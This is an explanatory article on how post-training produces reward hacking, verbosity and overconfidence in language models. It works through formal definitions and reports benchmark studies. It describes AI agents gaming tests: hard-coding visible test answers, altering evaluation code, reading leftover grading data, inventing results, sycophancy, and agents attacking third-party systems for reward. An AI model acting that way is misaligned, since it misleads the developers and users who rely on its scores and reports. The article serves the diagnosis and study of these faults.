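# Diagnosing reward hacking, verbosity bias and overconfidence in post-trained language models

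## How post-training turns a score into behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of documents until it can assign a sensible probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage on almost any subject, but it makes a poor assistant because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it produces the assistants that people use to look things up, write code and carry out longer tasks.

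Most post-training scores a model's answers, then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This can lead to three faults. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training score but fails or harms the purpose behind it. Verbosity is the habit of using more words than an answer's content needs. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds the share of answers that are right, as when a model claims to be 90% sure of each answer in a batch but gets 60% of them right.

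### Imitating written answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developers train the base model to predict those answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the full post-training process, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

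Imitation training does not score the answer as a whole. The model learns the length and tone of the demonstrations as well as their content, so long-winded demonstrations are enough to produce a long-winded model. Even in this kind of training, two measures of progress can disagree. After one pass through the data, the InstructGPT models began to get worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, but further passes (16 in all) improved people's ratings of their answers.

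### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves. Preference learning makes use of this. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

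P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to one prompt, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the rewards matters, since the right-hand side equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 0.5, they choose A about 62% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made.

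Those choices are noisy. The contractors who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. A reward model of this kind therefore predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would, which leaves considerable room for error on any single answer.

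The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm and added a penalty for moving too far from the imitation model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the assistant on the preference pairs themselves by minimising

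loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where w is the answer people preferred, l is the answer they rejected, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The quantity β log(π/π₀) does the work of a reward. If people tended to choose the longer answer in each pair, DPO can pass that tendency on to the assistant much as a reward model would. DPO also has a narrower range than reinforcement learning: as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out, it can learn only from preference data, while reinforcement learning can use any reward at all.

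### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Some tasks can be scored without subjective judgement. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Developers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained this way directly from a base model, with no imitation stage. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

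The DeepSeek team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that the model being trained tends to exploit such reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice for a related reason. Every training prompt had a programmatic check, so the developers saw no need for a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the training signal.

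A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the prompt was. PPO deals with this by training a second model, often about as large as the assistant, to predict the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

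Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem, the number used for DeepSeek-R1, and that four are right (reward 1) and twelve are wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so training makes the right answers considerably more likely and the wrong ones somewhat less likely. On an easier problem with twelve right answers, the advantage is +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

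In the simplest form of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the answer does well on the final check, a sound reasoning step gets the same credit as padding, an unjustified "clearly" or a shortcut that avoids the task. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which reduces the problem but requires a model that can judge the steps. The GRPO algorithm itself can also favour longer answers. *OR Else* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, with identifying this bias.

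Developers arrange these stages in different ways. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning and chat versions of their open model by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They made a third version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) for Apertus 1.5 that show reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT and then GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the experts' probabilities on text that the single model had written. A fault in a finished assistant may have arisen at any of these stages. Where developers release the intermediate checkpoints,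 researchers can test each one to see where the fault first appears.

### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is what the people training or testing a model want from it, and the proxy reward is the score that stands in for it during training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r\* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference, r\* − r̃, the proxy gap. A large gap does little harm on answers the model never writes, but it becomes a problem when training moves the model towards answers that score high on the proxy and low on the true objective.

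The gap between the score and the intended behaviour differs with each kind of reward. A reward model reduces the varied judgements of many people to one number. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and a model trained against it can come to rely on them. A verifiable reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working, so it is less safe than it looks.

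The gap between a training score and what developers want can have ordinary causes, as it did with InstructGPT. The contractors who ranked the answers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone. Ouyang and colleagues also knowingly used different standards for training and evaluation. They asked the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

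The damage depends on both the size of the gap between the proxy and the intended goal and how long training optimises the proxy. The second round of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because they had found that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking.

### How a small difference in reward becomes a habit

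The penalty on moving away from the starting model has a precise form. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem:

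π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

- x is the prompt and y is one possible answer to it.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives y in reply to x.
- r(x, y) is the proxy reward for that answer.
- β is the strength of the penalty: the smaller it is, the further the model moves for a given reward.
- Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(r/β) over all possible answers to x, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
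- π(y | x) is the probability of the answer after training, at the optimum.

The trained probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β), so a small difference in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model gives a short hedged answer 90% of the time and a long assured answer 10% of the time. The assured answer gets 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.1. If the hedged answer's reward is 0, its weight is 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the assured answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(0.5/0.1) = 0.1 × 148.4 = 14.84. After training, the model gives the assured answer 14.84/(0.9 + 14.84), or about 94%, of the time.

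Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.5 means that people prefer the assured answer only 62% of the time. Training turns this mild preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the model. If both answers are right 70% of the time, accuracy stays at 70%. If the hedged answer is 40 words long and the assured one is 200, the average answer grows from 56 words to 191.

The penalty explains why the share stops at 94%. At that point, average reward has risen from 0.05 to 0.47, and subtracting the penalty of 0.20 leaves a net value of about 0.276. A share of 100% would bring the average reward to 0.50 but raise the penalty to 0.23, for a slightly lower net value of 0.270. With β at 0.5, the assured share would reach only 23%. With β at 0.05, it would reach 99.96%, and doubling the reward difference while leaving β at 0.1 would give the same result. *Reward Bias Substitution*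 (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different assistants, because the sizes of the differences matter as well as their order.

Real training departs from the formula. A run may end before it reaches the optimum, and a model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers. Some recent recipes also drop the penalty. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had none, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest version of the assistant every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version rather than from the original model. The 94% figure is exact only in the idealised case, but the direction of the effect is the same in real training, and a weaker constraint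 leaves more room for drift.

The formula amplifies whatever the reward favours, which need not be confidence. InstructGPT, for instance, was sometimes verbose without sounding confident, giving "long hedging answers to simple questions".

### Three explanations for a higher score

In the example, average reward rises from 0.05 to 0.47 while accuracy does not change, so a developer who looked only at the reward would see a large improvement. A higher score may come from more capability (what a model can do by legitimate means when it tries), from one of the three faults, or from a flawed measure, such as a judge who prefers long answers or a test whose questions the model has already seen.

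More than one of these can be true of the same model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, at the same size, 85% of the time. Some of that gain reflected real improvement. On tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT also gave long, hedging answers, and a single preference rate cannot show how much these and the real improvement each contributed.

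Length is just as ambiguous when a program checks the answers. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that skipped imitation, answers became longer as accuracy rose, and both jumped when the developers raised the limit on answer length. No rater who might prefer long answers was involved, so the extra text probably helped the model solve problems. Still, a correct final answer is weaker evidence than it seems. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a base model's training data contain the test questions, reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can appear to work as well as training with true ones.

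Lamparth and colleagues considered developers who try to remove one bias from a reward, such as a preference for length. They proved that a correction can produce the same results on a fixed audit set whether it succeeds, shifts the model onto another bias, or overshoots and makes the model worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The auditor can distinguish the three outcomes by examining answers that the newly trained model writes and measuring the features that the correction did not target as well as the one that it did.

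## What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking has several definitions, and the same model can count as reward hacking under one but not another. Some definitions describe a weakness in a reward, while others describe what a trained model does on average or how it produced a particular answer.

### From an informal idea to a formal one

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential informal definition of reward hacking: the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it earns reward when it sees no mess. In another, a designer rewards bleach use because robots that clean well use more bleach, and the robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The bleach example is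 a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Someone still has to judge what the spirit of the intent was. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced that judgement with a second reward function, the true reward. Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Let J₁(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected reward under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

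J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any increase in the proxy then adds at least 1 to the true value, and leaving the kitchen uncleaned subtracts at most 1, so the true value cannot fall.

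That safety no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is the general rule. Over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not change this. Over a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided the policies do not all behave alike. Language models sample their answers, and training shifts the probabilities gradually,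 so the result for randomised policies applies to them. Almost any proxy that developers use in post-training is therefore hackable, so the label is a poor guide to whether a particular training run will lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that picks out actual failures. They saw two obstacles. If someone trains a model on the exact opposite of the true reward, the true reward falls, but nobody would call the opposite reward a proxy in the first place. And if training on a reasonable proxy gives mediocre results, that alone does not seem to be hacking. They dealt with both by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, which for a language model can be the model after imitation training. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively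 with the true reward on what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that training has optimised for such a proxy satisfies

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward. In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Under a base policy that drove much as people do, the two went together, and the true reward was −2,280. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely, and the true reward fell to −57,380. They also trained a language model against a small reward model while a larger one stood in for the true reward, which fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train on the larger reward model directly because they had found that, with enough optimisation, a model could hack that one too.

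### Where the formal definitions disagree

In this example, a starting model gives a short wrong answer 50% of the time, a short right answer 40% of the time and a padded right answer 10% of the time. The proxy rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 1.5, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.8, because padding wastes the reader's time. Very rarely, the model also gives a padded, confident and wrong answer, which has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.93 on the starting model's answers, so the proxy passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test. The table shows the starting model and three later policies, each with a higher proxy reward than the one before.

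| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy up, true reward down from the row above (Skalse and colleagues) | True reward below the starting model's (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Always short and right | 1.00 | 1.00 | No | No |
| Always padded and right | 1.50 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| Always padded, assured and wrong | 2.00 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |

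The two definitions classify correct but padded answers differently. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair of rewards is hackable, because moving from short to padded answers raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this model's behavior reward hacking, because its true reward of 0.80 is still well above the reference policy's 0.48.

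Whether a model counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' test also depends on the base policy. Suppose the comparison starts from a later checkpoint that gives short right answers 90% of the time, short wrong ones 8% and padded right ones 2%. Its true reward is about 0.92, the proxy and true rewards still correlate on its answers, and the padded model now counts as a hack. The test suits a developer deciding whether training has left the model worse than it began. The step-by-step comparison is more useful for finding when quality began to slip during training.

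### Judging a single answer

Both formal definitions average over everything a policy does, so they can miss hacking on individual problems. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of coding problems before training. After training, it solves 50% and fakes the other 50% with code that satisfies only the visible tests. Its proxy reward is now 100%, and its true reward has risen from 30% to 50%. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no reward hacking has occurred, even though half of the solutions are fake.

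Experimenters therefore tend to classify individual answers or runs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting hacks that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, counts a response as hacking if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the experimenters remove the loophole. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) require that an action score highly on an evaluation function and that the developers or users did not intend it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) decide in advance what counts as hacking. They plant specific shortcuts in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and have a program record whether a model uses them.

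As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, some researchers use "reward hacking" only for behavior during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation, including one applied to a deployed model. The broader sense is more practical for diagnosis because outsiders can rarely see the training runs of leading models. It also covers cases such as those in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), where models got high visible scores but did poorly on hidden safety objectives, without having been trained on the tasks.

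### Neighbouring faults

Honest failure is usually easy to tell apart from reward hacking, because a model that tries and fails also loses the reward. But weak ability can hide a tendency to hack, so a low exploit rate is not evidence of good behaviour in a model that can't get far enough to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, some models had trouble making progress in the more complicated tasks and so never reached the point where a hack was possible.

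An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Its training answers may be good by any standard, in which case the reward for them was correct and the model failed to generalise. Overfitting can be distinguished from reward hacking by grading the same training answers again under a stricter standard, which lowers the scores of hacked answers but not of overfitted ones. A program that fits only a handful of visible tests is an example of both.

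It is less clear whether memorised answers count as reward hacking. When a model recalls a solution from its training data, its answer is right, and a reward for right answers is accurate. The mistake is to infer from the score that the model can solve similar problems. Wang and colleagues include memorised solution patterns in their account of reward hacking, which makes sense if the true objective is the ability to reason, but not if the developers only wanted the answer.

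Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues trace it to raters who prefer answers that affirm their own views. The reward model learns to associate agreement with quality, and training then makes the assistant agree more. On that account, sycophancy is reward hacking. But the term describes only the behavior, which a model could presumably also learn by imitating deferential text.

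*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into tampering, where the model interferes with the process that computes the reward, and reward gaming, where the model leaves that process intact but exploits a mistake in what it rewards. A coding model that writes a program to fit only the visible tests is gaming the reward, while one that changes the tests is tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other act. The distinction still helps developers choose a fix. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar, admittedly fuzzy line between flawed rewards, which developers fix by changing what they reward, and loosely constrained environments, which they fix by tightening the constraints.

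### Hard cases

Code that hard-codes the visible tests recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. This is reward hacking by Amodei and colleagues' definition, and the code fails the counterfactual test as soon as someone substitutes new inputs. For a clearer case, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had a language model alter one test in each of 80 easy and 80 hard programming problems so that the test expected a wrong output. The model under study then had three attempts, with feedback after each, and in the default setting it could decline to submit anything. Only an incorrect program can pass every test, so passing them all counts as a hack. One could object that a model may reasonably treat the tests as the specification, since the instructions asked for code that passes them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that their tasks may contain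 such ambiguities, but point out that in most of their settings at least one model had a low exploit rate. The option to decline also weakens the objection.

The same faulty test can also deny reward to a model that writes a correct program. That model has not hacked the reward, because its true reward is high and its proxy reward is low. The definition of Skalse and colleagues is symmetric, so this program and the one that fits the faulty test together make the pair of rewards hackable. They acknowledge that good behaviour with a low score is usually less worrying than bad behaviour with a high score. In training, though, the first leads to the second when some of the answers that GRPO compares fit the faulty test. Those answers get a positive advantage and the correct ones a negative one, so the update makes correct programs less likely, even though no model tried to cheat.

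The third row of the table is a padded answer that a reward model prefers. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much the true objective values brevity. If the extra words do the reader no harm, the true reward has not fallen and neither formal definition applies. If they do a little harm, Skalse and colleagues' condition holds and Laidlaw and colleagues' probably does not. Amodei and colleagues' definition may or may not apply, since padding seems too mild to pervert the spirit of a request for help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, counts a model's neglect of qualities that the score leaves out as one mechanism of reward hacking, and concision is often such a quality.

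Confident guesses are even harder to classify. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 on average and admitting ignorance scores 0, so training favours guessing. If the developers care only about the number of right answers, the proxy matches their objective and guessing is the correct strategy. But if they think a confident wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the true value of guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Guessing then raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, so it is clearly reward hacking. Checking answers one at a time would not reveal this, because the 30% of guesses that happen to be right pass every check and the rest look like ordinary mistakes. The problem is the policy of guessing confidently, which can be detected only by comparing confidence with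 accuracy over many questions.

### Whether intent matters

None of these definitions requires a model to know that it is cheating. Amodei and colleagues observe that from the agent's point of view a loophole is "not a bug", only a feature of how its environment works. They also cite an example with no intent to deceive, in which an evolutionary algorithm that had to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses "situationally-aware reward hacking", but it defines reward hacking itself as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward, whether or not the model is aware of doing so.

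Requiring awareness would also considerably reduce the number of runs counted as reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures hacking by AI agents on machine-learning tasks that contain optional planted shortcuts. Two automated judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and another language model then read the agents' accounts of their work. In 404 runs (59.3%), the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Requiring this kind of awareness would exclude the other 41% or so, while a looser standard would keep 92.4% of the hacks. In 291 runs, the agent had identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. These figures rest on the agents' own accounts, in which they may omit what influenced them or rationalise it afterwards.

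Whether a model is aware that it is taking a shortcut matters for predicting what it will do next and for choosing a remedy. A model that misread the task may need only clearer instructions, while one that can describe the shortcut and takes it anyway probably needs a different reward. Experimenters can partly distinguish these cases by changing the incentive and checking whether the behavior changes. In one setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues test a customer-service assistant that has to give every customer a link for rating its performance. They measure how much more often the assistant leaves out the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones. An assistant that omits links by mistake would do so about equally often for both groups, so a gap between them indicates that the omission is related to the rating.

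### Are verbosity and overconfidence kinds of reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues count verbosity as reward hacking, and they call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, its most common form. The best argument for their view is that verbosity arises through the same mechanism as the undisputed cases. Raters who struggle to judge a complex answer take length as a sign of thoroughness, the reward model learns that association, and the assistant learns that adding words is an easier way to gain reward than adding insight. Verbosity differs from hard-coded tests mainly in how much damage each instance does. Wang and colleagues extend the reasoning to fabricated explanations, since a confident fabrication scores better than an admission of uncertainty when an evaluator rewards only final answers that look logical. Treating all of these as one phenomenon is also useful for prediction,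 because it implies that a developer who removes one easy route to reward should expect the model to try others.

One argument for treating verbosity and overconfidence as separate faults from reward hacking is that each can arise without a reward that favours it. Verbosity can come from long-winded demonstrations or from GRPO's own bias towards longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against a reward model and found that its stated confidence stayed at the starting level until they added a length penalty, a case they call reward bias substitution. Optimising the original reward therefore did not automatically produce overconfidence, although its appearance under the altered reward fits Wang and colleagues' account well. Reward hacking can also occur without either fault, since a program that hard-codes its tests can be short and express no confidence.

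The second argument is stronger as a matter of definition, but the first often correctly explains a particular model. The two are compatible because reward hacking is a relation between a reward and a behaviour, while verbosity and overconfidence are behaviours. A tester can measure either behaviour in a finished model without knowing how its developers trained it, but can't establish reward hacking from the behaviour alone. Verbosity is a product of reward hacking when the reward favours extra words that add nothing, and training on that reward has made the model wordier without better serving the true objective. The same holds for overconfidence, with unearned certainty in place of extra words.

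Two assistants may give the same 200-word reply to a question that needs 40 words, one because it was trained on long demonstrations and the other because its reward model scored longer replies higher. Only the second is a case of reward hacking. Rewriting the demonstrations would help the first assistant but might do little for the second, because training would still reward longer replies.

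## Measuring reward hacking when tests give the reward

### Why an automatic check rewards any route to a pass

An automatic check usually doesn't measure how a model got its result, so a fake solution that passes gets the same reward as a sound one. In the formula given earlier for the model's probabilities after training, a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing multiplies the weight of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of every failing answer unchanged. When β is small, failing answers nearly disappear, and passing answers keep the same proportions relative to each other as before training.

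Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 2% of its attempts at a coding problem. Shortcuts pass 95% of the time and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Before training, honest passes make up 0.98 × 0.20 = 19.6% of all attempts, and shortcut passes make up 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. After training, shortcuts account for 1.9/21.5, or about 9%, of the model's answers. On a harder problem, where honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, the share is about 66%, even though the reward, the penalty and the starting rate of shortcuts are the same. If developers drop the penalty, nothing preserves the starting proportions of honest and shortcut attempts, and the approach that passes more often tends to keep gaining share.

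The same arithmetic implies that training can't reinforce a shortcut the model never tries, so a flawed check causes harm only if the model sometimes happens to exploit the flaw.

### Evidence that training causes the habit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents that could run commands, read and write files, and work for up to 15 minutes. The tasks involved processing data, tracing faults through server logs, speeding up code and rebuilding damaged files. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without network access, and its instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct answer. The study separately used fixed rules to search the agent's log for six kinds of exploit, such as reading leftover grading data, altering the evaluation code or inventing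 intermediate results, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used one in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four groups of tasks.

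Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models differ throughout post-training. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also skipped the imitation stage, in which a model trains on examples of orderly work. Either difference could have raised its exploit rate. Other companies' models fit the same pattern (0.9% for GPT-4o against 11.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3), but they also differ in capability and training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with reinforcement learning and had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, so the method does not always lead to a high rate.

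The exact rates deserve some caution. The reported rates for V3 within each group of tasks run from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is lower than a single exploit would produce. Each model attempted ten instances per group, with six steps each, and one exploit in 60 steps is 1.7%. Even if all 35 of the longer task chains belonged to one group, one exploit would be about 1.1%. This discrepancy is a reason to rely on the size of the gap between the two models rather than the exact rates, since it does not account for a gap of 13 points.

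Experiments that change the training give stronger evidence of cause. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which training on deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites the Countdown-Code experiment, in which imitation data containing 1% cheating examples primed a model for severe hacking during later reinforcement learning. That result fits the arithmetic above, where the final share of shortcuts depends heavily on how often the model tries them at the start.

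An incentive alone is often not enough to produce hacking. *BAITBENCH* describes experiments that preceded its benchmark, in which five agents worked on autoresearch, an open-source project where an agent repeatedly tries to improve the training of a small language model. None of them cheated. The researchers then told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results, cut their computing budget and set targets they could not reach, but still saw no clear cheating. In a different project, the researchers removed the rules that prohibited specific cheats, and agents cheated in four of five runs. The paper attributes the lack of cheating in autoresearch to its stricter procedure and clearer instructions, and suggests that an open-ended task gives an agent endless legitimate adjustments to try. The experiments tested finished models in new settings, so they show that hacking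 can be hard to elicit but do not show that it is hard to train into a model.

### Comparing visible tests with hidden ones

The held-out gap is a model's score on tests it can see minus its score on hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measured it on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test would use all three in one query. A reference program passed both sets, so the tasks were possible.

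In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, but length predicted the gap in any one run only roughly (R² = 0.21).

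The gap can have different causes, as two of the programs show. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones, a gap of 97 points. Another agent wrote a database whose features each worked alone but could not share information. It scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but they say the database's failure was not deliberate hacking. They found that deliberate exploits were rare overall, and that most of the gap came from features that did not work together or from unhandled edge cases.

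Part of the reason is that the hidden tests are harder than the visible ones. An honest programmer who ran out of time could also pass the simple tests and fail the combinations. A held-out gap is easier to interpret when the two sets are equivalent, as when a researcher sets aside a random share of the same tests. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents more of the difficult tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

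The compiler run also shows how selecting attempts by their visible test scores can produce a hack. The search procedure that managed the agent's attempts already had a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The procedure kept the table of stored answers instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

*BAITBENCH* makes the same comparison in machine learning. An agent builds a model that predicts a number or a label from 50 measurements, and the researchers planted a shortcut in the visible data but not in the hidden data. In one task, the same entities (such as users or devices) appear in both the training and the visible test sets, so an agent can look up an entity's typical value instead of predicting it. In another, each visible test case has near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so there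 is nothing to learn.

Because the researchers generated the data, they know the best score a model can reach without the shortcut. In the entity task, 40% of the variance comes from a learnable pattern, 40% from an offset specific to each entity, and 20% from noise. A model that learns the pattern perfectly still has an error of √(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.77 standard deviations. The shortcut is to average each entity's four training examples, which reduces the error on the visible test to about √(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.5. An error of 0.5 on a reasonably large visible test set is therefore evidence of the shortcut, even before anyone runs the hidden test. The hidden data contain new entities, so no method can do better than 0.77 on them.

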